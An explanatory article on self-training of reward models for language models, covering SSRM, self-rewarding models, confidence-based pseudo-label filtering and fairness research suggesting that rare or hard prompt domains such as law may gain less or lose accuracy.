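# Do self-trained reward models neglect hard and rare prompt domains?

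## How does a reward model learn from its own labels?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt, or predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models because people can't grade every answer a language model writes during training. Developers instead collect human judgements on a smaller set of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of further human judgements. Collecting those judgements is slow and expensive. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to supplement a small set of them through self-training, in which the reward model labels new examples, a filter selects some of those labels, and the model trains on them as if people had supplied them.

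Training a reward model on its own labels may help mainly on the kinds of prompts it already judges well. Suppose a company has 100,000 human comparisons of everyday chat answers and 1,000 comparisons of answers to legal questions. It trains a reward model on all of them, then uses the model to label a much larger set of unlabelled answers from both fields. The model picks the better chat answer most of the time, so its chat labels add a lot of fairly accurate training data. On legal questions it does little better than chance, so many of the labels it adds would be wrong. Filtering out the doubtful labels could leave law with an even smaller share of the training data than before. However, the gains on chat could still carry over to law, because good answers in both fields may have enough in common, such as staying on the question and not inventing things.

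Law is a prompt domain, meaning a class of prompts, like mathematics or safety, for which researchers can report reward accuracy separately. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Models fine-tuned for reward modelling mostly trailed strong general-purpose language models, probably because good legal preference data is scarce and general preferences hardly transfer to law. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, describes a similar mismatch. Supervision may exist for only a few kinds of behaviour, while the finished reward model has to work across many.

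### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. Many models turn these into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, state it for individual users; without the user it reads as follows, where r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x:

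P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If people preferred a, the training loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

This is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which of two answers is preferred. When the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the model gives it a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 when the scores are equal and to 2.13 when the preferred answer trails by 2 points. Training therefore changes the model most when the preferred answer trails by a wide margin, and hardly at all when it leads by one.

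The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers to a prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss. In their example, the two answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet the worse answer to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the better answer to the second. A high average score on legal prompts therefore doesn't indicate how well the model judges legal answers.

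*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a number for each answer, from generative ones, which read the prompt with both answers and write a verdict. In the simplest case, the verdict is the letter A or B. The probability of that letter serves as the model's confidence, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct letter.

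The policy is the language model that trains on these judgements. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the reward model roughly the role that the environment has in standard reinforcement learning, as the source of the learning signal. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common optimisers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually compares each score with a baseline from a second learned network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four answers scoring 3, 1, 1 and −1 get values of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the first becomes more likely and the last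 becomes less likely. Scores of 103, 101, 101 and 99 would have the same effect, so here too only comparisons within a prompt matter.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without any scores. A reward model can still label the pairs by picking the better response in each. Whether the reward model gives scores or picks winners, its judgements are a proxy for what people want, and any errors in them enter the policy's training.

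### Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling

The clearest case of a reward model training on its own labels is Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), which He, Wang and colleagues described in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, published in September 2024. Part of their motive was that nobody can gather human preferences for every conceivable domain, as in the legal example. They took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight open datasets and hid most of the labels. Their main models were two generative ones, one built on Google's Gemma-2B-it and the other on Meta's Llama3-8B-it.

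1. **Seed training.** The model trains on a small labelled portion, the seed labels. Gemma got a quarter of the data (175,000 pairs) and Llama a sixteenth (43,750).
2. **Pseudo-labelling.** The model reads every unlabelled pair and picks the answer with the higher probability. That pick is the pseudo-label, a label produced by the model itself and then used as training data. SSRM uses hard labels, so a pick at 51% and a pick at 99% both become a plain "A".
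3. **Selection.** A pair stays only if the probability of the pick reaches the confidence threshold, which He and colleagues set at 0.8.
4. **Retraining.** The model trains for one pass on the seed labels plus the surviving pseudo-labels, with the same loss for both.
5. **Repetition.** The new model labels the whole unlabelled pool afresh. The experiments ran three such rounds.

Because step 5 rebuilds the selection each time, a legal pair that failed the threshold in the first round can pass in the second, and a pseudo-label can flip. The totals in the paper imply that the acceptance rate (the share of unlabelled pairs that pass the threshold) rose from about 8% in Llama's first round to 47% in its third, and from 26% to 43% for Gemma. He and colleagues do not break these figures down by domain, so the acceptance rate for safety prompts, for example, is unknown.

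The paper is inconsistent about step 4. In its pseudocode, each round updates the model from the previous round, but in its appendix, every round starts from the same initial checkpoint to avoid overfitting. If the experiments followed the appendix, a mistake can pass from one round to the next only through the pseudo-labels, because the weights are reset. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model and skipped seed training.

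He and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that training on all the pseudo-labels would yield a final model that performs identically to the initial one. They cite the textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006), but its claim is limited to training that minimises the number of mistakes. Suppose the seed-trained model already makes as few mistakes on the seed labels as any model of its kind could. It makes none on the pseudo-labelled pairs, since those labels are its own answers. No other model of its kind can then do better on the two sets combined, so the unlabelled data has no effect.

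That argument also applies to the confident pairs alone, since the model makes no mistakes on those either, so a confidence threshold would not get around it. SSRM gets around it through its loss function. If the model prefers answer A with 60% probability and the pair is labelled simply "A" for training, the loss on that pair is 0.51, and a model that preferred A with 90% probability would have a lower loss. Raising that probability changes parameters that also affect other pairs, so the model's preferred answer can change on some of them. *Semi-Supervised Learning* allows for such cases, noting that margin-maximising methods push the decision boundary away from the unlabelled points and that in other cases it is unclear what self-training really does.

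The remark is closer to true for soft labels, which keep the full probabilities. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) notes that a student image classifier identical to its teacher would get no training signal from the teacher's soft labels, and its method adds noise to the student's training. In SSRM, the threshold should raise the proportion of correct pseudo-labels, but only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

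### When the judge also writes the answers

In SSRM, the prompts and answers exist beforehand and the reward model is separate from the policy. Eight months earlier, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had used one language model, Llama 2 70B, for both roles. The model wrote answers and judged them with the same parameters, an arrangement called self-rewarding. The paper is therefore evidence about a self-improving language model more than about a reward model on its own.

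The seed data consisted of 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,775 examples of judging answers. People had ranked the answers in the judging examples but had not written verdicts, so an early version of the model wrote verdicts with scores, and Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking. The judging examples therefore lean towards cases that the early model could already judge correctly.

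In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts. The current model writes four answers to each prompt and grades every answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, with one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on. It grades each answer three times and averages the scores to reduce noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless they tie. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model writes and grades the answers in the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

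There is no counterpart to the 0.8 threshold here, so a lead of a third of a point is enough to make a pair. The training answers also change from round to round because the policy that writes them changes, whereas SSRM keeps relabelling the same pool. The new pairs only teach the model to write better answers, so any improvement in judging is a by-product of the shared parameters. The new prompts imitate the seed prompts, so a domain that is nearly absent from the seed data will probably stay nearly absent.

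*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a later theoretical account, simplifies the judge further. It drops the written verdict and uses the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own answer as the reward.

Other groups have since varied the labelling and the filter, mostly for reward models proper:

- Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, start from 15% of the human labels. Their filter first looks for pairs with one clearly good and one clearly bad answer (probabilities above 0.55 and below 0.45), then for pairs with a wide enough gap, and training stops when too few pairs of either kind remain. The finished reward model trains a policy with PPO.
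- The generative GRAM-R² model of Wang and colleagues trains on written reasons as well as labels. A second model supplies the reasons, and a pseudo-label has to survive both a majority vote over repeated runs and a confidence threshold.
- Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use no human labels for this training at all. They combine the model's current verdicts on a pair with its pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and give the pair no label if the two cancel out.

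All three methods use agreement or confidence to decide which labels are good. Both signals come from the model's own judgement, which can be consistently wrong about a domain such as law.

### Hard domains and rare domains

The legal domain in the example is both rare and hard, but a domain can be one without the other. A domain is rare if it has a small share of the training prompts, and hard if the reward model often picks the wrong answer in it.

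Everyday questions are common and mostly easy. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, sorted four general preference datasets by task and found that requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each. On the Chat category of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, He and colleagues' Llama model was right 96% of the time after seed training alone.

The Chat Hard category of the same test shows that a domain can be both common and hard. Its prompts are also conversational, but the same model got only 41% right, which is worse than guessing. He et al. attribute this to opposite biases in the two categories, since Chat tends to favour the longer answer and Chat Hard the simpler one. More data of the same kind doesn't reliably fix the problem. When all the original labels were restored, the larger Llama model reached 65%, but the smaller Gemma model stayed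 at 37.5%.

A few hundred pairs of working and broken programs in a collection made up mostly of chat would be a rare but easy domain. Djuhera and colleagues checked dataset labels against an independent reward model. The two agreed on only 70% to 80% of pairs in the general datasets, but a code dataset had fewer conflicts, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. Rarity alone does not make a domain easy or hard. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each make up just 2% to 6% of the general datasets, but these percentages don't measure how well a reward model judges them.

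Legal drafting is a rare and hard prompt domain. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the specialised reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the better draft 64% of the time, and the small InternLM2-1.8B-Reward did so exactly 50% of the time.

Rare and hard domains can be neglected for different reasons. When the training loss averages over all pairs, a domain with 1% of the pairs contributes 1% of the terms, so it has little influence on what the model learns. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) hypothesizes, but has not measured, that this leaves the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases prone to overconfidence. If so, a confidence threshold is least reliable where labels are scarcest. In a hard domain, cues such as length may mislead the model, or it may lack the knowledge needed to judge the responses.

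Rare domains and hard domains need different remedies. More labels, or more weight on the existing ones, should help a domain that is merely rare, but this has not been enough in law. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that adding legal preference data did not consistently improve on training with general pairs, and that how the pairs were built mattered more than how many there were. Giving the judge better information did help. When Huang and colleagues included a reference answer with each legal question, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. Self-training adds more labels, which should help in a rare but easy domain because most of the pseudo-labels will be correct, but in a hard domain the extra labels repeat the model's existing mistakes.

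## Why can self-training widen accuracy gaps between groups?

The suspicion that self-training repeats a model's mistakes in hard domains comes from research on classification. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) examined which groups gain accuracy from semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A group could be a class, such as photos of dogs, a finer category within a class, or online comments that mention people of a particular race. Groups that the classifier already handled well usually gained the most, and some groups that it handled badly lost accuracy. These results come from image and text classifiers, not reward models.

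Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25 labelled photos from each of ten classes and on the remaining photos without their labels. Accuracy on cars started high and kept rising, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When they cut the labelled photos to 12 per class for half of the classes, accuracy on dogs ended up lower than before the classifier trained on any unlabelled photos.

### Pseudo-labels as noisy labels

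Semi-supervised methods produce pseudo-labels in different ways. MixMatch averages the model's predictions over several randomly altered copies of an item and sharpens the average towards one class. UDA (Unsupervised Data Augmentation) assigns no explicit label, but penalises the model when its prediction for an altered copy differs from its prediction for the original. Zhu and colleagues treat the model's prediction as a label in both cases, which lets them treat semi-supervised learning as ordinary training on a dataset with some wrong labels. The model is more likely to mislabel difficult items, so groups with low baseline accuracy get more wrong labels.

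Their theory covers a simple case with two rounds. A classifier trains to convergence on N_L labelled items and then labels N_U unlabelled ones. A new classifier trains on all N = N_L + N_U items. Its true error equals its error measured against the pseudo-labels, plus a correction for the pseudo-labels being wrong. If every item has one true label, that correction can't exceed the share of wrong labels in the training set. Adding a standard bound on the error against the pseudo-labels gives Theorem 2, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

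error after self-training ≤ e · N_U/N + s + √( 2 log(4/δ) / N )

Here e is the baseline error, the error rate after training on only the labelled items. The factor N_U/N appears because the original labels are correct, so only the pseudo-labelled part of the data contains mistakes. Zhu and colleagues call this the major source of disparity between groups. They also prove a lower bound on the correction, which shows that a classifier that learns to reproduce its pseudo-labels almost perfectly also reproduces almost all of their errors.

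The sharpness term, s, is the probability that a label drawn from the model's predicted probabilities differs from the most probable label. A soft pseudo-label of 60% "dog" and 40% "cat" contributes 0.4. The term is zero for methods that use hard labels, such as SSRM, because a hard label puts all the probability on one class.

The square-root term shrinks as the dataset grows, which is why unlabelled data can help at all. N should count independent items, but a pseudo-label depends on the item it belongs to, so the effective number lies between N_L and N. Zhu and colleagues assume the ideal case, in which random alterations make all N items independent, but they warn that poor alterations could make the square-root term a major source of disparity too.

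*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) had earlier found a similar trade-off by splitting discrimination into bias, variance and noise. Unlabelled data left the bias unchanged, reduced the variance and increased the noise. A group gains if the drop in variance outweighs the added noise. This is less likely when many of the group's pseudo-labels are wrong.

### The benefit ratio

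Raw gains in accuracy are hard to compare across groups. A group at 95% can't gain ten points, while a group at 50% can. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the gain from self-training by the gain that full true labels would have brought:

benefit ratio = (accuracy after self-training − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with full true labels − baseline accuracy)

The benefit ratio is a group's accuracy gain from self-training divided by the gain it would get from full labels. Suppose a group starts at 60% accuracy and would reach 80% with full labels. If self-training raises it to 75%, the ratio is 0.75. If self-training lowers it to 55%, the ratio is −0.25. A ratio of 1 means self-training did as well as full labels, and a ratio above 1 means it did better. Zhu and colleagues propose that a fair method should give every group the same ratio.

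Calculating the benefit ratio requires a training run with true labels for the whole dataset, which developers normally don't have. The SSRM experiments included such runs, so benefit ratios can be calculated for reward models too. The ratio is also unstable when full labels would improve accuracy only slightly. If they would add one point, a one-point change in measured accuracy moves the ratio by 1.0.

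To connect the ratio to their theory, Zhu and colleagues replace each of the three accuracies with the matching error bound. They assume that the true labels and the pseudo-labels are equally sharp, so the sharpness terms cancel. Corollary 1 then gives a proxy for the benefit ratio:

proxy = 1 − (e · N_U/N) / Δ, with Δ = √( 2 log(4/δ) / N_L ) − √( 2 log(4/δ) / N )

Δ is the most that extra data could lower the bound. For a group with 400 labelled items, 4,000 items in all and δ = 0.05, the two square roots are 0.1480 and 0.0468, so Δ is 0.1012.

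- With a baseline error of 5%, wrong pseudo-labels add 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the bound. The proxy is 1 − 0.045/0.1012, or about 0.56.
- With a baseline error of 20%, they add 0.18, and the proxy is about −0.78.

The proxy becomes negative when a group's baseline error exceeds about 11%. Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled data raises this threshold only to 14.8%, so the proxy stays negative for a group with 20% error.

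These figures compare upper bounds and do not predict accuracy. The bound for the classifier trained on 400 labels is 14.8% in both cases, since it depends only on the number of labels. One group's real error is far below this bound. The other's is above it, which should happen at most one time in twenty if the labels are unambiguous. A gap in the proof helps explain this. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a classifier fitted to the data, but the inequality requires a classifier chosen before anyone looks at that data. A complete proof would need another term for the model's flexibility, which Zhu and colleagues mention only as a possible extension. Developers therefore can't use the 11% figure to decide when to stop self-training. The theory does give a reason to expect lower benefit ratios where baseline accuracy is low, and experiments can check that.

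### Hard groups of equal size

In the main experiments, every group had the same number of labelled and unlabelled items, so differences in group size can't explain the results. The weak groups were comparable to prompt domains that are hard but not rare.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, using between 25 and 50 labels per class. They also used UDA and a text method called MixText on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, with between 100 and 200 labels per topic. On both datasets, classes with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, and some classes with low baseline accuracy had ratios close to zero.

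Random error in the baseline is unlikely to have produced this pattern. If a class has a high baseline by luck, its measured gain shrinks and its benefit ratio usually falls, so the error would make strong classes appear to benefit less.

CIFAR-100 is a closer parallel to prompt domains. Its photos have 100 narrow categories grouped into 20 broad ones. Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier to predict only the broad categories, then measured its accuracy on each narrow one. They found the same pattern, with negative ratios for some categories. They found it again on Jigsaw Toxicity, a dataset of online comments, where the classifier learned to classify them as toxic or non-toxic and the groups were based on the race or gender of the people mentioned.

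Unequal gains were more common than losses, which were clearest when labels were few and unevenly spread. With 150 labelled photos on CIFAR-10, 20 from each of five classes and 10 from each of the others, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under UDA. In most other cases, Zhu and colleagues found that the strong groups improved more than the weak ones, but the weak ones did not decline. Some classes that started below 30% accuracy also improved. They suggest that powerful methods improve the model overall, so one group can gain without another losing, and that relabelling the data in every pass corrects some early mistakes.

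### Balancing the data and adding labels

The theory implies two remedies, which are to balance the amount of data across groups and to add labels to reduce the baseline error. Zhu and colleagues tried both on Jigsaw. They started with 400 labelled comments in their natural proportions, then balanced these by drawing more often from small groups. Next they balanced the unlabelled comments as well, and finally they doubled the number of labels. The table gives the benefit ratios in percent.

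| Comments | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Labelled balanced, 400 | Both balanced, 400 | Both balanced, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Toxic, Black | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Toxic, Latin | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Toxic, white | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Non-toxic, Black | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
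| Non-toxic, Latin | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Non-toxic, white | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |
| **Spread (standard deviation)** | **19.28** | **17.29** | **15.29** | **7.64** |

The spread fell from 19.28 to 15.29 with balancing and to 7.64 with twice the labels. The number of groups with negative ratios fell from three to two, then one, then none. The mean ratio rose slightly with balancing, from 12.5% to 13.7%.

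The paper is inconsistent about the last column. An appendix lists the same spread of 7.64 for 1,200 labels and a spread of 11.69 for 800. More labels reduced the spread in both versions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Individual entries are less reliable than the trend. After balancing, each group had about 142 test comments, so one comment changes a group's accuracy by 0.7 points. If full labels would add ten points, that moves the benefit ratio by 7 percentage points. A group's size in the raw data also poorly predicted whether it gained. Before balancing, the largest group, toxic comments mentioning white people (3,254 comments), had a negative ratio, while the smallest, toxic comments mentioning Latin people (282 comments), had one of the highest.

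Zhu and colleagues say balancing the unlabelled data is impractical because it requires knowing which comments are toxic. Balancing prompt domains mostly avoids this problem, because a developer can tell that a prompt is about law without knowing which of two answers is better.

### Replications

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 500 labels and a different method, FixMatch. FixMatch trains the model to give a heavily altered image the same label it confidently gave a lightly altered version of the same image. Using the same benefit ratio, they again found that the strong classes improved and the weak ones got worse.

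An and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise gender in one collection of face photos, then adapted it with unlabelled photos from another. FixMatch raised accuracy on the new collection from 74.4% to 83.9%, but the variance in accuracy across groups rose from 6.9 to 8.2. With milder alterations (cropping and flipping), accuracy reached only 77.1% and the variance was 12.2. This fits Zhu and colleagues' warning about poor alterations, although a second fairness measure, the gap in error rates between races, moved in the opposite direction. When An and colleagues balanced the pseudo-label loss across groups, the variance fell to 2.8 and accuracy rose slightly.

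*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that FixMatch assigned far more photos to some CIFAR-10 classes than to others, even though the labelled and unlabelled photos were evenly spread across classes. It attributed this imbalance to similarities between classes. *DeCrisisMB* (2023) found that pseudo-labels for tweets about disasters also drifted towards the leading classes. Some classes with accurate but scarce pseudo-labels did worse than classes with less accurate but more plentiful ones, which the share of wrong labels alone would not explain.

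Results on more realistic data are weaker. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested self-training on several datasets whose training and test data differ. On online comments grouped by the identities they mention, pseudo-labels changed worst-group accuracy from 66.6% to 66.9%, well within the variation between runs, while full labels gave 69.4%. On product reviews, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile fell from 54.2% to 52.3%.

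Language models that train on their own writing can also develop wider gaps. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), differences between demographic groups grew over repeated rounds even while the models were still getting better at predicting the next word. Unlike the labeled setting, this one has no labels to get wrong, but here too the usual measure of progress did not show the gaps.

### When unlabelled data narrowed the gaps

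The clearest counterexample is *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (Menghini, Delworth and Bach, 2023), in which self-training narrowed the accuracy gap between classes. CLIP is a model trained on images with text, and it can sort images into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise. Menghini and colleagues had it label images for six specialised tasks, such as identifying flowers or textures. They kept the same number of its most confident labels for every class and used them to tune CLIP's prompts. Over repeated rounds, the weak classes gained 22.85 points of accuracy on average and the strong ones lost 0.3, which they called the "Robin Hood effect".

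To find the cause, they then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features. With two labelled examples per class and pseudo-labels above a confidence of 0.95, the strong classes pulled ahead as usual. The weak classes caught up when the classifier was given 16 of CLIP's own labels per class instead, and overall accuracy was similar. The two setups differed in both the source of the labels and the rule for selecting them, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Both differences are relevant to reward models, which usually start from a pretrained language model and could keep a fixed number of pseudo-labels per domain.

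The source of the unlabelled data may also matter. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trained a model to classify memes, using GRPO and a reward based on the majority of the model's own five answers. On ArMeme, a four-class collection of Arabic memes, the average score across classes (macro-F1) rose from 0.597 to 0.612, mostly because of gains on the rarer classes. On FHM, a collection of hateful and harmless memes, macro-F1 fell by one point and the model's bias towards answering "not hateful" grew. The paper's explanation is partly that the unlabelled Arabic memes came from the same sources as the labelled ones, and partly that a majority is harder to reach among four classes, so the reward took effect more often on borderline cases.

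People can also label the difficult items and leave the easy ones to the model. *Not All Labels Are Equal* (2021) did this for object detection. In the first cycle, adding pseudo-labels to the human ones improved detection in the three worst-performing classes (bottles, potted plants and chairs). *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks* (2019) built a fairness goal into pseudo-labelling and improved accuracy and fairness over training on labelled data alone.

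*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that retrain on data containing their own earlier outputs. It found that existing biases stay stable if training is consistently calibrated, so that each new model is about as biased as its training data. Hard pseudo-labels probably make this calibration harder to achieve, since they treat a 60% guess as a certainty.

Self-training risks widening accuracy gaps between groups, but it did not always do so in these studies. The gaps mostly widened when the model selected labels by confidence alone, and mostly narrowed when researchers controlled how many labels each group received or had people label the hard cases.

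### From classes to preferences

The classification evidence about drift between similar classes does not carry over directly to reward models. When a classifier labels a dog as a cat, the dog class loses an example and the cat class gains one, so some classes grow at the expense of others. A reward model only picks "A" or "B", so it can choose the worse of two legal answers but can't turn a legal prompt into a chat prompt. CIFAR-100's narrow categories and Jigsaw's identity groups are better comparisons for prompt domains because the classifier did not have to predict those groups.

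The assumption that each item has one true label also fails for preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. By their criteria, preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from unclear prompts, rather than from mistakes.

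Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A model that labels the pair "A" has made the best possible choice, but the label is still wrong for 30% of people, and Theorem 2 counts that 0.3 as label error. Corollary 1 leaves out the same disagreement among the human labels because it assumes that human and pseudo-labels are equally sharp. Including it cancels the 0.3, so choosing "B", which is wrong for 70% of people, adds 0.4 instead of 0.7. Mistakes on divided pairs are therefore less serious than the original formula implies. Divided pairs also make weak domains harder to identify, because a domain where people often disagree will have low measured accuracy even if the reward model is as good as it could be.

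Reward models tend not to distinguish such pairs from clear-cut ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.84 when people clearly agreed, and 0.76 when most of them had called the pair a tie. Self-training could therefore make a model confidently favor one answer on questions that divide people.

A domain full of nearly equal answers might gain nothing from self-training while other domains improve. This would match a mathematical example in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020), where pseudo-labels improved a simple classifier only if there was a gap between the two classes. When the data extended to the boundary between the classes, the retrained classifier made exactly the same predictions as before.

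The assumption that samples are independent is also doubtful for preferences. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, which all share the prompt and often share an answer. If the 4,000 items in the worked example were worth only 1,000 independent ones, the break-even baseline error would fall from 11% to about 6%.

Zhu and colleagues describe their two-round setting as a worst case, because repeated relabelling can correct mistakes. SSRM ran three rounds, so it might do better than the theory implies. But relabelling more often doesn't always help. Sagawa and colleagues tested self-training on satellite photos and found that Noisy Student, which relabels only between full rounds of training, raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. Two methods that relabel continuously lowered it to 33.7% and 32.1%. Like Noisy Student, SSRM relabels between rounds, which is mildly encouraging.

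The theory also assumes that labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. But developers may well collect human labels where they are cheap, such as on everyday chat, and then apply the model to everything else. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023) tested self-training with several classifiers and found that it performed much worse when the labelled data was a biased sample than when it was a random one. On some datasets, it did worse than training on the labelled data alone. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies the related case in which a minority group's share differs between the labelled and unlabelled data.

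Transfer between domains could offset some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that learning to classify one group can help with another, which makes a group's effective number of examples larger than its actual size. For a reward model, standards learned from chat could lower the baseline error on law. But the amount of transfer between groups varies a lot. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a group's proportion of the training data is crucial to its accuracy in some cases and irrelevant in others, and linked the difference to how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation. The early signs for law are discouraging, since general preferences hardly transferred to legal tasks in the tests described earlier. Transfer may be stronger between mathematics and code than between either one and chat, but these classification studies can't show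 whether it is.

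## What does keeping only confident labels do to rare and hard prompts?

Wrong pseudo-labels can make self-training work less well for some domains than others, and so can the confidence threshold. The threshold keeps more labels from domains where the model is often confident, so a domain where the model is less sure can fall behind even if every label kept is correct.

### How a domain's share shrinks

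Suppose a reward model labels a pool of 10,000 pairs, of which 9,000 come from domain A (everyday chat, say) and 1,000 from domain B (law). In A, 70% of the pairs pass the threshold, and in B only 20% do. Training then uses 6,300 new pairs from A and 200 from B. B's share of the pseudo-labelled data has fallen from 10% to 3.1% in one round. Only the ratio between the two acceptance rates matters:

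B-to-A ratio after selection = B-to-A ratio in the pool × (B's acceptance rate / A's acceptance rate)

Here that is 1/9 × 2/7, or two pairs from B for every 63 from A. Seed labels reduce the effect slightly. If the model also trains on 1,000 seed labels, 100 of them from B, B makes up 4% of the whole training set.

B's share in the second round depends on which pairs the model labels next. SSRM relabels the same pool each time, so B would start again with 1,000 pairs. If both acceptance rates stay the same, so does B's share. If training on so much chat raises A's rate to 85% while B's stays at 20%, the second round keeps 7,650 pairs from A and 200 from B, and B's share falls to 2.5%. With A at 85%, B's rate would have to reach 24% to keep its share at 3.1%. A rate of 40% would raise B's share to 5%.

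The decline is much faster if each new pool has the same proportions of A and B as the pairs that passed the previous round. A fresh pool of 10,000 would then contain about 308 pairs from B. At the original rates, 62 of those would pass, along with 6,785 from A, so B would make up 0.9% of the pairs that passed.

A smaller share doesn't necessarily make the model worse at law, since it now has 200 more legal labels than before. The risk is greatest where two domains teach the model opposite preferences, as Chat and Chat Hard do for answer length, because the larger domain then has more influence.

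### Fewer labels, but cleaner ones

*LEASE* (2024), which trains reward models for reinforcement learning outside language, keeps only confident pseudo-labels because a smaller but more accurate set should harm the reward model less.

The two-domain example shows what this costs. Suppose the model picks the better answer in 90% of A's pairs and 60% of B's. Suppose also that its score gaps (the better answer's score minus the worse one's) follow a bell curve in each domain, with the spread that produces acceptance rates of 70% and 20% at a threshold of 0.8. Other thresholds would then give these results:

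| Threshold | Kept from A | Correct in A | Kept from B | Correct in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 8,248 | 93% | 708 | 63% | 7.9% |
| 0.8 | 6,300 | 97% | 200 | 71% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 4,544 | 99% | 42 | 78% | 0.9% |

A high threshold gives B fewer but more accurate labels. Even at 0.9, where only 42 remain, B's labels are less accurate than A's with no threshold.

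In some domains a higher confidence threshold makes the labels worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied image and text classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is too low, just as a pseudo-label filter drops low-confidence labels. They proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate for groups whose accuracy starts at 50% or above, and less accurate for groups that start below 50%.

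A reward model's accuracy can also fall below 50%, as SSRM's Llama model's did on Chat Hard, at 41%. If that model were equally inaccurate on similar pairs in the unlabelled pool, and its score gaps were distributed like B's, only 31% of the labels kept at a threshold of 0.8 would be correct. Filtering would then do more harm per label than keeping everything.

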